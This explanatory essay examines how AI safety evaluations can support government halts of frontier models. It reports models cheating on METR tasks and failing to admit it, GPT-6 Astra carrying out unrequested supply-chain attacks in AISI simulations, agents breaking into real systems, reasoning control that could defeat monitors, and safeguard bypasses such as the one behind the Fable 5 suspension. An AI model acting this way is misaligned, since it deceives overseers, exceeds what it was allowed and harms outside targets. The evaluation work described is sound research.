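Extra computing doesn't help much on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models far larger computing budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside hacking. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, ten times the usual budget added about 12 percentage points, although the gain varied widely between models and they used only 12 problems. On two software benchmarks whose usual budgets were already large, the gain was 0.3 to 1.3 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical reasoning, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points.

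AISI explains that computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. A low score in hacking may therefore be far below the model's real limit, while a low score on a medical questionnaire may be close to it. It isn't safe to assume that biological weapons resemble either case. Scores also rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark, when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more than one answer. This matters because a real attacker can usually try again.

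Testers may also have the wrong version of the model. After AISI published its first results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it received a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in the model's development), which performed better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted that some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one its users got. An all-clear based on those tests would not have applied to the version customers used.

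The tasks can also be too easy. AISI's collection of narrow hacking tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the low cap of 2.5 million tokens. Once that happens, the test can't measure how much harder a task the model could complete.

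Some dangers may have no test tasks at all. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the abilities most relevant to loss of control. Government institutes have private tests that cover some of these abilities, including AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't easily check what those tests leave out.

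A test result from before release can become out of date even if the developer never changes the model, because tools keep improving and computing gets cheaper. Testers once gave models 100,000 tokens for each FrontierMath problem, and a million later became common. An attack that costs too much when testers examine a model may be affordable a year later.

These problems were smaller when the American and British institutes published their first joint tests in late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Many models of that period soon got stuck, so a bigger computing budget mostly raised the cost of a test without improving the results. AISI dates the change in hacking tests to models released from November 2025. It also found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a tester who keeps the same cap will miss more with each generation.

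### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI's simulated attack on a company network is a good case for judging how much a small number of attempts can establish. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. No model finished it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens per attempt.

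AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached that limit. An AISI paper on seven earlier models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, had also found no point at which extra computing stopped helping.

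In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to confirm the apparent doubling of a dangerous ability in about a month, though a government might want to act on such a result.

Three successes in ten attempts are plausible for a model whose true success rate is anywhere from about 7% to 65%, the 95% exact confidence interval. At 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only about 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and at 65%, it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so a true rate of 50%, for example, fits both results.

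Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so comparing the results directly is better. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would divide those nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

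AISI has other reasons to think the newer checkpoint is stronger. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had not done. But a regulator with only the results from The Last Ones could not tell whether the danger had doubled or stayed the same. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but that doesn't establish that they were equally good at hacking.

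### What a clean result rules out

Small samples are even harder to interpret when nothing bad happens. Suppose a model never attacks an outside target in 60 runs of a simulation. It may be a model that never does this, or one that does it occasionally but, by chance, didn't in those 60 runs.

Let p be the probability of an attack in each run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sheet would happen only 5% of the time:

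(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 60 clean runs, the formula gives 4.9%. The following table applies it to a model that people use a million times a day and assumes AISI's average cost of $10 per hacking attempt.

| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest rate they leave plausible | Cases per million uses at that rate | Cost of the runs |
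|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 | $100 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 | $600 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 | $2,990 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $30 million |

The third column is calculated as if every use gave the model the same opportunity as the test, which is much too pessimistic for most behaviour. A request for a recipe, for example, gives the model no opportunity to attack a software company. If one use in a thousand resembles the test, 60 clean runs are consistent with up to about 49 attacks a day, rather than 49,000. For a model with several million daily users, the smaller figure would be several times higher.

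*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same statistics to work out which harms benchmarks can rule out. Testers need 299 clean trials to rule out a harm that occurs 1% of the time, and AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that. Kaur finds that current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small to rule out rare and catastrophic harms.

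A well-aimed test can do better than the table suggests. Suppose a skilled attempt to draw out harmful behaviour succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts from a fixed list, and a safer model to one in 2,000. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt is then as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to those prompts. Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the mathematics, and no one has measured them for a real test. Still, they give an institute with one week good reason to spend it on better attempts rather than more prompts of the same kind.

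The formula also depends heavily on the runs being independent. If the 60 runs consist of six scenarios repeated ten times each, and the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the testers have only six pieces of evidence, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to about 39%. Most real tests fall between these extremes, because rewording a scenario changes some, but not all, of the model's behavior.

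People who want to misuse a model keep trying requests until one works and then tell others, so a failure that was rare in testing can become common in use. OpenAI accepts a similar limit on its own tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a statement that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Three measurements of one model

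In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, a problem that more data would not have solved. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

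Each way of scoring the cheating gave a very different horizon, as METR (2026) set out:

- Counting it as failure, which is METR's normal method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours.

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. It is so high because, after METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. The full set of 228 tasks included only five that would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

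A horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. If a law blocked any model with a horizon longer than a 40-hour working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's normal scoring and fail under the other two methods, so the law would have to specify in advance how to treat cheating.

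METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. It may well be right, but this is an expert judgement about several kinds of evidence, and OpenAI, whose model was being tested, supplied the other benchmark scores.

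Cheating can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks, which is an exception to the rule that scores are lower bounds. The problem is not limited to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that every model it examined for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

METR thought any worse tendencies in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have come to light, because the model's cheating was fairly easy to see and OpenAI had detected and reported other misconduct by the model inside the company. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-deployment evaluation can't determine whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

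### When a model recognises the test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and they may behave differently as a result. The easiest way to measure this awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) contrasts the 20.6% with 1 to 2% for an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, also reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. If this holds generally, some models will look safer in tests than they are.

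Counting how often models mention being tested probably misses most cases in which they recognize a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) checked whether measurements of internal activity in six openly available models could separate test questions from ordinary conversations. Given one of each, the best measurement identified the test question more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the researchers gave the models questions from an honesty test, at most 0.2% of the answers contained a clear sign that the model recognized the test.

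The internal measurement did not predict which answers would mention a test, either. But when the researchers strengthened the internal signal, the models wrote more about being tested, so the signal has some effect on what they write. These results should be read cautiously because the models were far smaller than frontier ones, and the measurement may partly have picked up differences in style and subject between test questions and ordinary chat.

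There is less direct evidence about frontier models. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not mention this. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's findings, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested that it was considering the possibility of a test. That is much higher than the rates found by counting how often models mention being tested, but the methods and models differ, so it isn't evidence of a steady rise since 2025.

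It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to Bharadwaj's summary, joint work by AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. thezvi agreed with Anthropic that recognition was not yet distorting Opus 4.6's results much, but expected later models to recognise tests better and mention it less. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

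If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 clean runs of the same kind of test may be no better as evidence than 60, because the model could have recognised all of them.

### When a lower bound is enough

A lower bound can still justify a halt if it is above the threshold. Suppose a law let the government block any model that can finish The Last Ones more than 5% of the time. The first Mythos checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The government could block it because even the low end of that range is above 5%.

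Consistent results allow a much higher threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model than GPT-6 Astra, took control of the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its attempts, which puts its true success rate above about 74%. That result would be enough for a halt at a threshold of 50%, but neither of the Mythos results on The Last Ones would be. A strong result should therefore be taken seriously even when the sample is small, though middling results from small samples call for caution.

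Most of the problems with short tests lead testers to underestimate a model. Too little time, a poor scaffold, a low token cap or an early checkpoint can hide an ability, but none of them can help a model complete an attack that is beyond it. Incomplete elicitation therefore weakens a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability much more than a finding that it has one. If testers are already worried by what they found in a week, a second week would probably worry them more.

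Testers can also check a success in a way they can't check a failure. They can read the record of what the model did, look for cheating or a fault in the set-up, and run the attack again. These checks are worth doing because faulty tests do inflate results. Caban cites a review that found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular benchmarks for AI agents. One had a set of airline-booking tasks, and an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them. After a failure, testers have no record of what the model would have done with a better scaffold.

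The asymmetry is weaker when the question is how often a model does something, not whether it can. Suppose testers want to know whether a harm occurs in 1% of a model's answers or in 0.5%. At 1%, they should expect about five cases in 520 prompts. By Kaur's figures, finding only one case would be evidence for the lower rate, and finding none would be about 1.4 times as strong. An all-clear from a decent benchmark therefore deserves some trust when the harm is a common one.

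Test evidence is also weaker for tendencies than for abilities. A model that completes a 32-step network takeover has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the exercise. But if it attacks an outside company in a simulation because it has worked out that the company isn't real, the test would exaggerate the danger. The test would understate the danger if the model held back because it suspected someone was watching. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, which could therefore be too low or too high as an estimate of how often it would do so in a real network.

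## What a finding of danger proves

A test shows what a model did under the testers' conditions. Before halting a model, a government also needs to know whether the model would do similar damage outside the test, where networks have defenders, the developer's safeguards are on and attackers already have other tools. GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because AISI, Apollo Research and OpenAI all tested it, and their results seem to conflict.

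### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulated hacking exercises with its cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a full supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, Help Net Security reported. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

Both AISI and OpenAI knew about the attacks when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to customers on 3 September 2026. Any government could have read about them that day, because OpenAI summarised AISI's findings in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The security company Socket discussed the findings a day later in a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI published its full report on 28 September.

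OpenAI's summary gives a rate of 12% (60 of 499 runs), much lower than the rate in AISI's report, and has no figures for older models. It isn't clear why the rates differ. The gap is probably too large for chance alone, so the two figures may count different behaviour or come from different sets of scenarios. If a law blocked any model that did this in more than 20% of runs, GPT-6 Astra would fail on AISI's figure and pass on OpenAI's.

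The wording of the instructions made an even bigger difference. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell from 60 to 2 in 500 runs. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to depend on ambiguity about what the exercise allowed. The two remaining cases are still worrying, because the model went ahead despite a fairly plain instruction. In a group of runs especially likely to go wrong, the model considered the limits of its task every time and still often broke them.

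AISI built the scenarios to draw this behaviour out. The model faced a difficult challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. The results give little evidence of how often GPT-6 Astra would attack anyone during a task such as fixing a company's website.

The model also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, so the results could exaggerate the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before breaking their limits. A model that attacks systems it takes to be simulated could therefore damage real ones by mistake.

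AI agents have also done this outside simulations. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. It had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Help Net Security reported that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files. These incidents make AISI's simulations more credible, although they don't show how often GPT-6 Astra would attack a real target.

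GPT-6 Astra looked better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in other tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo gave its result little weight because it had only three days and GPT-6 Astra often mentioned being tested.

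GPT-6 Astra could be more careful than GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary coding and still be more likely to cheat in a hard hacking exercise. AISI's finding is therefore good evidence of a specific fault, but not evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more dangerous overall. That fault might still be enough to justify a halt order, because being more careful with other tasks wouldn't excuse it.

### Simulated networks and real ones

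When AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its simulated networks had no active defenders, and its tests did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

Part of that uncertainty lasted only eight months. AISI built harder networks, and by December two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest, Zero Energy, in every run they finished. The April target was too easy, but anyone who dismissed the result for that reason might have badly underestimated the next few models.

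Zero Energy still has no human defenders, and the misconfigured router let the models start as if they were already inside. A real attacker would have to get in first, then avoid or outpace the security team. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside.

Some of these gaps may make the test harder than reality. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Criminals can choose their targets, so a model that would fail against a large bank might still shut down a small hospital. A government therefore has reason to worry even without proof that a model can defeat the best defences.

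Some tests avoid part of the problem by using real software. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model scored 100% on a benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of them during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw that testers had given it but succeeded with another that it remembered.

OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. GPT-6 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. This is stronger evidence of danger than a win on a simulated network, because the flaws existed in real software. It is still incomplete, since an attacker who breaks V8 must also get past the browser's other protections.

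Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests with a similar advantage. The company gave the model current, off-the-shelf software and hardware to attack, without planting any flaws.

### Tests with the safeguards off

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off, so the results show what could happen if the safeguards failed, someone stole the model, or the developer ran it internally without safeguards. Measuring how often the public version would complete an attack requires a separate test.

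A government shouldn't assume that safeguards remove the danger. In December 2025, AISI reported that every system it had tested had a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Jailbreaks were becoming harder to find, but how much harder depended on the effort each company had put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

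Monitoring is another safeguard, and AISI found signs that it may become less reliable. Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. When AISI told GPT-6 Astra to write its reasoning in a particular way, it did so in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning might be able to leave out evidence of misbehavior.

AISI acknowledged that it did not test whether GPT-6 Astra could actually avoid detection. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told the model to attack a decoy system and hide what it was doing. A monitor that saw both the model's actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. AISI's finding is a good reason to keep testing the monitors, but it doesn't show that they have failed.

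OpenAI itself concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for hacking, which covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In response, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls, strengthened its safeguards and then released the model. To justify a halt, a regulator would need evidence that the strengthened safeguards were inadequate, which neither OpenAI's finding nor AISI's simulations provide.

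### What attackers can already do

Blocking a model prevents harm only if attackers can't do the same thing with something else. If a model helps a criminal find a flaw that he could have found with free software, blocking the model achieves little. Testers therefore need to compare the model with the tools already available.

In AISI's supply-chain test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same kind of attack about a fifth as often as GPT-6 Astra, so blocking only GPT-6 Astra would have reduced the problem without removing it. The contrast was clearer on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, as Help Net Security noted, AISI tested the models working alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. An expert working with GPT-5.6 Sol might have done much better than the model did by itself.

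Models that anyone can download are another important comparison, because a government can't easily withdraw them. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. It later found a smaller gap, but cautioned that this gap did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, halting one company's model will keep its abilities from criminals for only some months.

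### When the threshold comes after the result

Testers can't tell from a rate of 29.2% alone whether it is too high. A government that had already seen AISI's figures could set a limit of 10%, which would block GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. A limit of 5% would block both, and a limit of 30% would block neither. If officials choose the limit after seeing the results, a company can reasonably suspect that they chose it to get the outcome they wanted.

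OpenAI's biology tests show how much discretion remains even when a threshold exists. The company used four sets of questions to judge whether GPT-6 Astra could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It based the thresholds on human experts' performance. Because the model refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a success.

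| Test | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The result of the third test depends on whether refusals count as successes. Counting them as successes is cautious, because a model that won't answer may still know the answer, but doing so almost certainly overstates what the model knows.

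OpenAI decided to treat the model as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. It is also considering retiring two of the three tests on which the model exceeded the threshold, because scores may now be too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. That makes scientific sense, but if a law depended on those tests, retiring them could remove the legal reason for a pause without making any model safer.

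There is even less agreement about more extreme biological dangers, such as helping an expert design a new threat. OpenAI replaced two of its three old tests with three new ones, which left four, and found that GPT-6 Astra was below the threshold on all of them. It said three of the four thresholds were difficult to set. It chose those three with help from a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to revise them. OpenAI says it was working on the new tests before it began testing GPT-6 Astra, so there is no particular reason to think it chose them to help this model pass. Still, a regulator could avoid that suspicion by publishing the test and the threshold before anyone runs the test.

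### A biology trial with 153 novices

Medical researchers deal with the same problem by registering their plans in advance, and Hong and colleagues (2026) did this for AI in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI models that score well on biology questions also help novices succeed in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had about ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed their statistical plan before learning who was in which group.

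Of the novices with AI, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people with AI and five without. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a single laboratory task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

AI may therefore have slightly hindered the novices, or it may have more than doubled their chance of success at a typical task. So few people completed the work that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

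The trial is still good evidence against relying on question-and-answer tests alone. Models were already outperforming experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they clearly did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. A government that ordered a halt in mid-2025 because of those scores would have assumed a link between benchmark scores and novices' laboratory skill that the best available trial did not find.

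The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out more than a year after the models in the trial, and novices may also have become better at using AI. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step. A null result with old models doesn't show that new models are harmless, so it is a reason to run the trial again.

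AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer, by December 2025 it had found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, which may partly explain why this result differs from the trial's. But AISI also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. This conflicts more directly with Hong and colleagues' finding, and it is hard for outsiders to judge which result is the better guide because AISI keeps its biology methods confidential.

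A large trial with current models would be much stronger evidence for a halt than another benchmark score, but it would be slow. Hong and colleagues published their results on mid-2025 models in February 2026, and by that summer developers had released much more capable ones. A government that insists on this kind of evidence will usually be deciding about models that are no longer the newest.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

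In June 2026 the US government acted on a finding of danger when none of this evidence was public. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was for general use, while only selected customers could use Mythos.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. The order did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic said it had to shut everyone out to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

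The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly acted after Amazon gave the administration a report on a way to bypass the safeguards. Lawmakers then asked to see the evidence.

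On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. CAISI tested Anthropic's fix for the bypass, and the government withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The administration said it had acted to protect national security. It feared that hostile users could get past the models' safeguards, and the White House was reportedly concerned about China's access in particular. Since Fable has the same abilities as Mythos, a bypass could give any customer abilities that Anthropic had meant to restrict to a few vetted users. An order against foreign users fits these concerns. A government that believes a rival state could exploit a bypass also has a reason to act within days and to keep the details out of writing.

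The order may not have been the administration's first step, either. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Dario Amodei had resisted. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

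Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood what the bypass could do. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government's letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said that a demonstration it reviewed had used the bypass to find a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass.

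Anthropic also distinguished this bypass from a universal jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had never promised that narrower bypasses were impossible. It relied on making them limited or hard to develop, and on monitoring to catch the people who used them. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts, and it said the government had not followed such a process here.

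The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass unlocked any dangerous ability that users couldn't already get elsewhere, which testers could check. Anthropic says it checked and found none. But it relied on a report that it only believed to be the basis of the order, so it may not have seen the government's whole case. Without the government's full evidence, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic refuted that case or only a weaker version of it.

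One would expect an 18-day suspension followed by a fix whether the danger was real or minor, so the return of the models doesn't show which it was. If the danger was real, the order gave Anthropic a strong incentive to fix it, and the government lifted the controls once it had. If the danger was minor, the government took two products off the market and then found a reason to allow them back.

When access returned, the company committed to giving the government new frontier models to test before release and to setting up research teams to work on the government's concerns. It also committed to working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is and a shared plan for responding to one. Such a scale might have helped in June, when both sides accepted that a bypass existed but disagreed about how much it mattered.

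### What the suspension shows about a pause

The suspension proves that the US government can get a frontier model switched off within hours. It is much weaker evidence that a government test can justify an industry-wide pause. The order covered two Anthropic models, both already released. It did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, and it did not apply to other companies. The government used an export law, so the users' nationality mattered as much as the model's abilities.

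Government testers had examined Fable before its launch, but their results apparently did not trigger the halt. If the bypass was as serious as the administration feared, the testers had missed it; if it was as minor as Anthropic said, their work gave a better picture of the danger than the report that led to the order.

CAISI's testing mattered more at the end, when the government had to decide whether to lift the controls. A short test can show fairly convincingly whether a known bypass still works, which is much easier than establishing whether a model is safe. But testers who confirm that one bypass no longer works learn little about the bypasses nobody has found.

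Politics makes the case harder to interpret. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In September, Lutnick told Axios that the government trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked", according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Two days later, a Pentagon official said the company was still a supply-chain risk. This doesn't show that the June order was a punishment, but a halt order needs to be based on danger, and Lutnick cited the company's obedience rather than any reduction in danger.

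### Would the same standard halt every release?

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. This is the closest the June dispute came to the question of an industry-wide pause. The argument works if the standard is that a government should withdraw any model for which somebody finds a narrow bypass, because every developer's model would eventually fail that test.

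If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 63% after 1,000 independent attempts and over 99% after 5,000. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, so even a much lower success rate would not protect the model for long. AISI's experience partly supports Anthropic. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found even universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, although they found none in Fable before its launch.

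But the administration could apply a narrower standard consistent with its stated concern, withdrawing a model only when a bypass gives hostile users a dangerous ability they can't get from models already available. Most new releases would pass, because only a model ahead of the others in some dangerous field could fail. The standard would affect the leading companies most, and would stop applying to a model once its rivals caught up.

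On Anthropic's account of the facts, Fable would have passed the narrow standard, because GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Anthropic therefore has a good objection whichever standard the government used. If it used the broad one, the rule was unworkable. If it used the narrow one, the rule was reasonable but officials got the facts wrong, and that mistake would be no reason to expect a halt across the industry.

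Later events fit the narrow standard somewhat better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after declaring its hacking abilities critical, and the US government was among the first to test it. OpenAI said the model was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor but didn't claim that jailbreaking it was impossible. If one narrow bypass were enough for a suspension, GPT-6 Astra would have been an obvious candidate. But the government may simply have treated two companies differently.

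Anthropic expected readers to find an industry-wide halt absurd and so reject the standard. A pause campaigner could accept the halt instead. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear to be possible today, and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. If the abilities the safeguards restrict are dangerous enough, it might be reasonable to stop every new release until safeguards improve.

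Anthropic would reply that narrow bypasses give users very little, and that its monitoring can catch broader ones quickly. Testers can check the first claim by giving the same tasks to the bypassed model and to models already on sale. They would have to check the second claim by attacking the released model while Anthropic's monitors were running and recording how much they achieved before anyone stopped them.

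## How far government testers depend on developers

Government testers need a company's permission to attack a model while the company's monitors are running. Without it, they would look like any other attackers, and the company could block their accounts. Most of a pre-deployment evaluation also depends on the developer's cooperation, including access to the model itself. A government that halts a model because of a test may therefore be relying on evidence the company helped shape.

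### What testers need from the developer

In a January 2026 paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. In practice, a tester needs at least seven things, and each can distort the result if it comes late, is incomplete, or is chosen to make the model look good.

| What the developer supplies | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
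| Model version | An early version may be weaker than the one customers get. |
| Scaffold | With poor tools, the model fails at tasks it could complete. |
| A version with safeguards off | Without it, a refusal can look like inability. If it is the only version on offer, testers learn nothing about the safeguards. |
| Computing | Usage limits reduce the number and length of attempts. |
| Training history | Testers can't tell whether the model has already seen their questions, or whether training taught it to hide bad behaviour. |
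| Internal test results | The developer can pass on the reassuring ones and leave out the rest. |
| Timetable | Late access leaves no time to repeat a faulty test, or to act on a bad result before release. |

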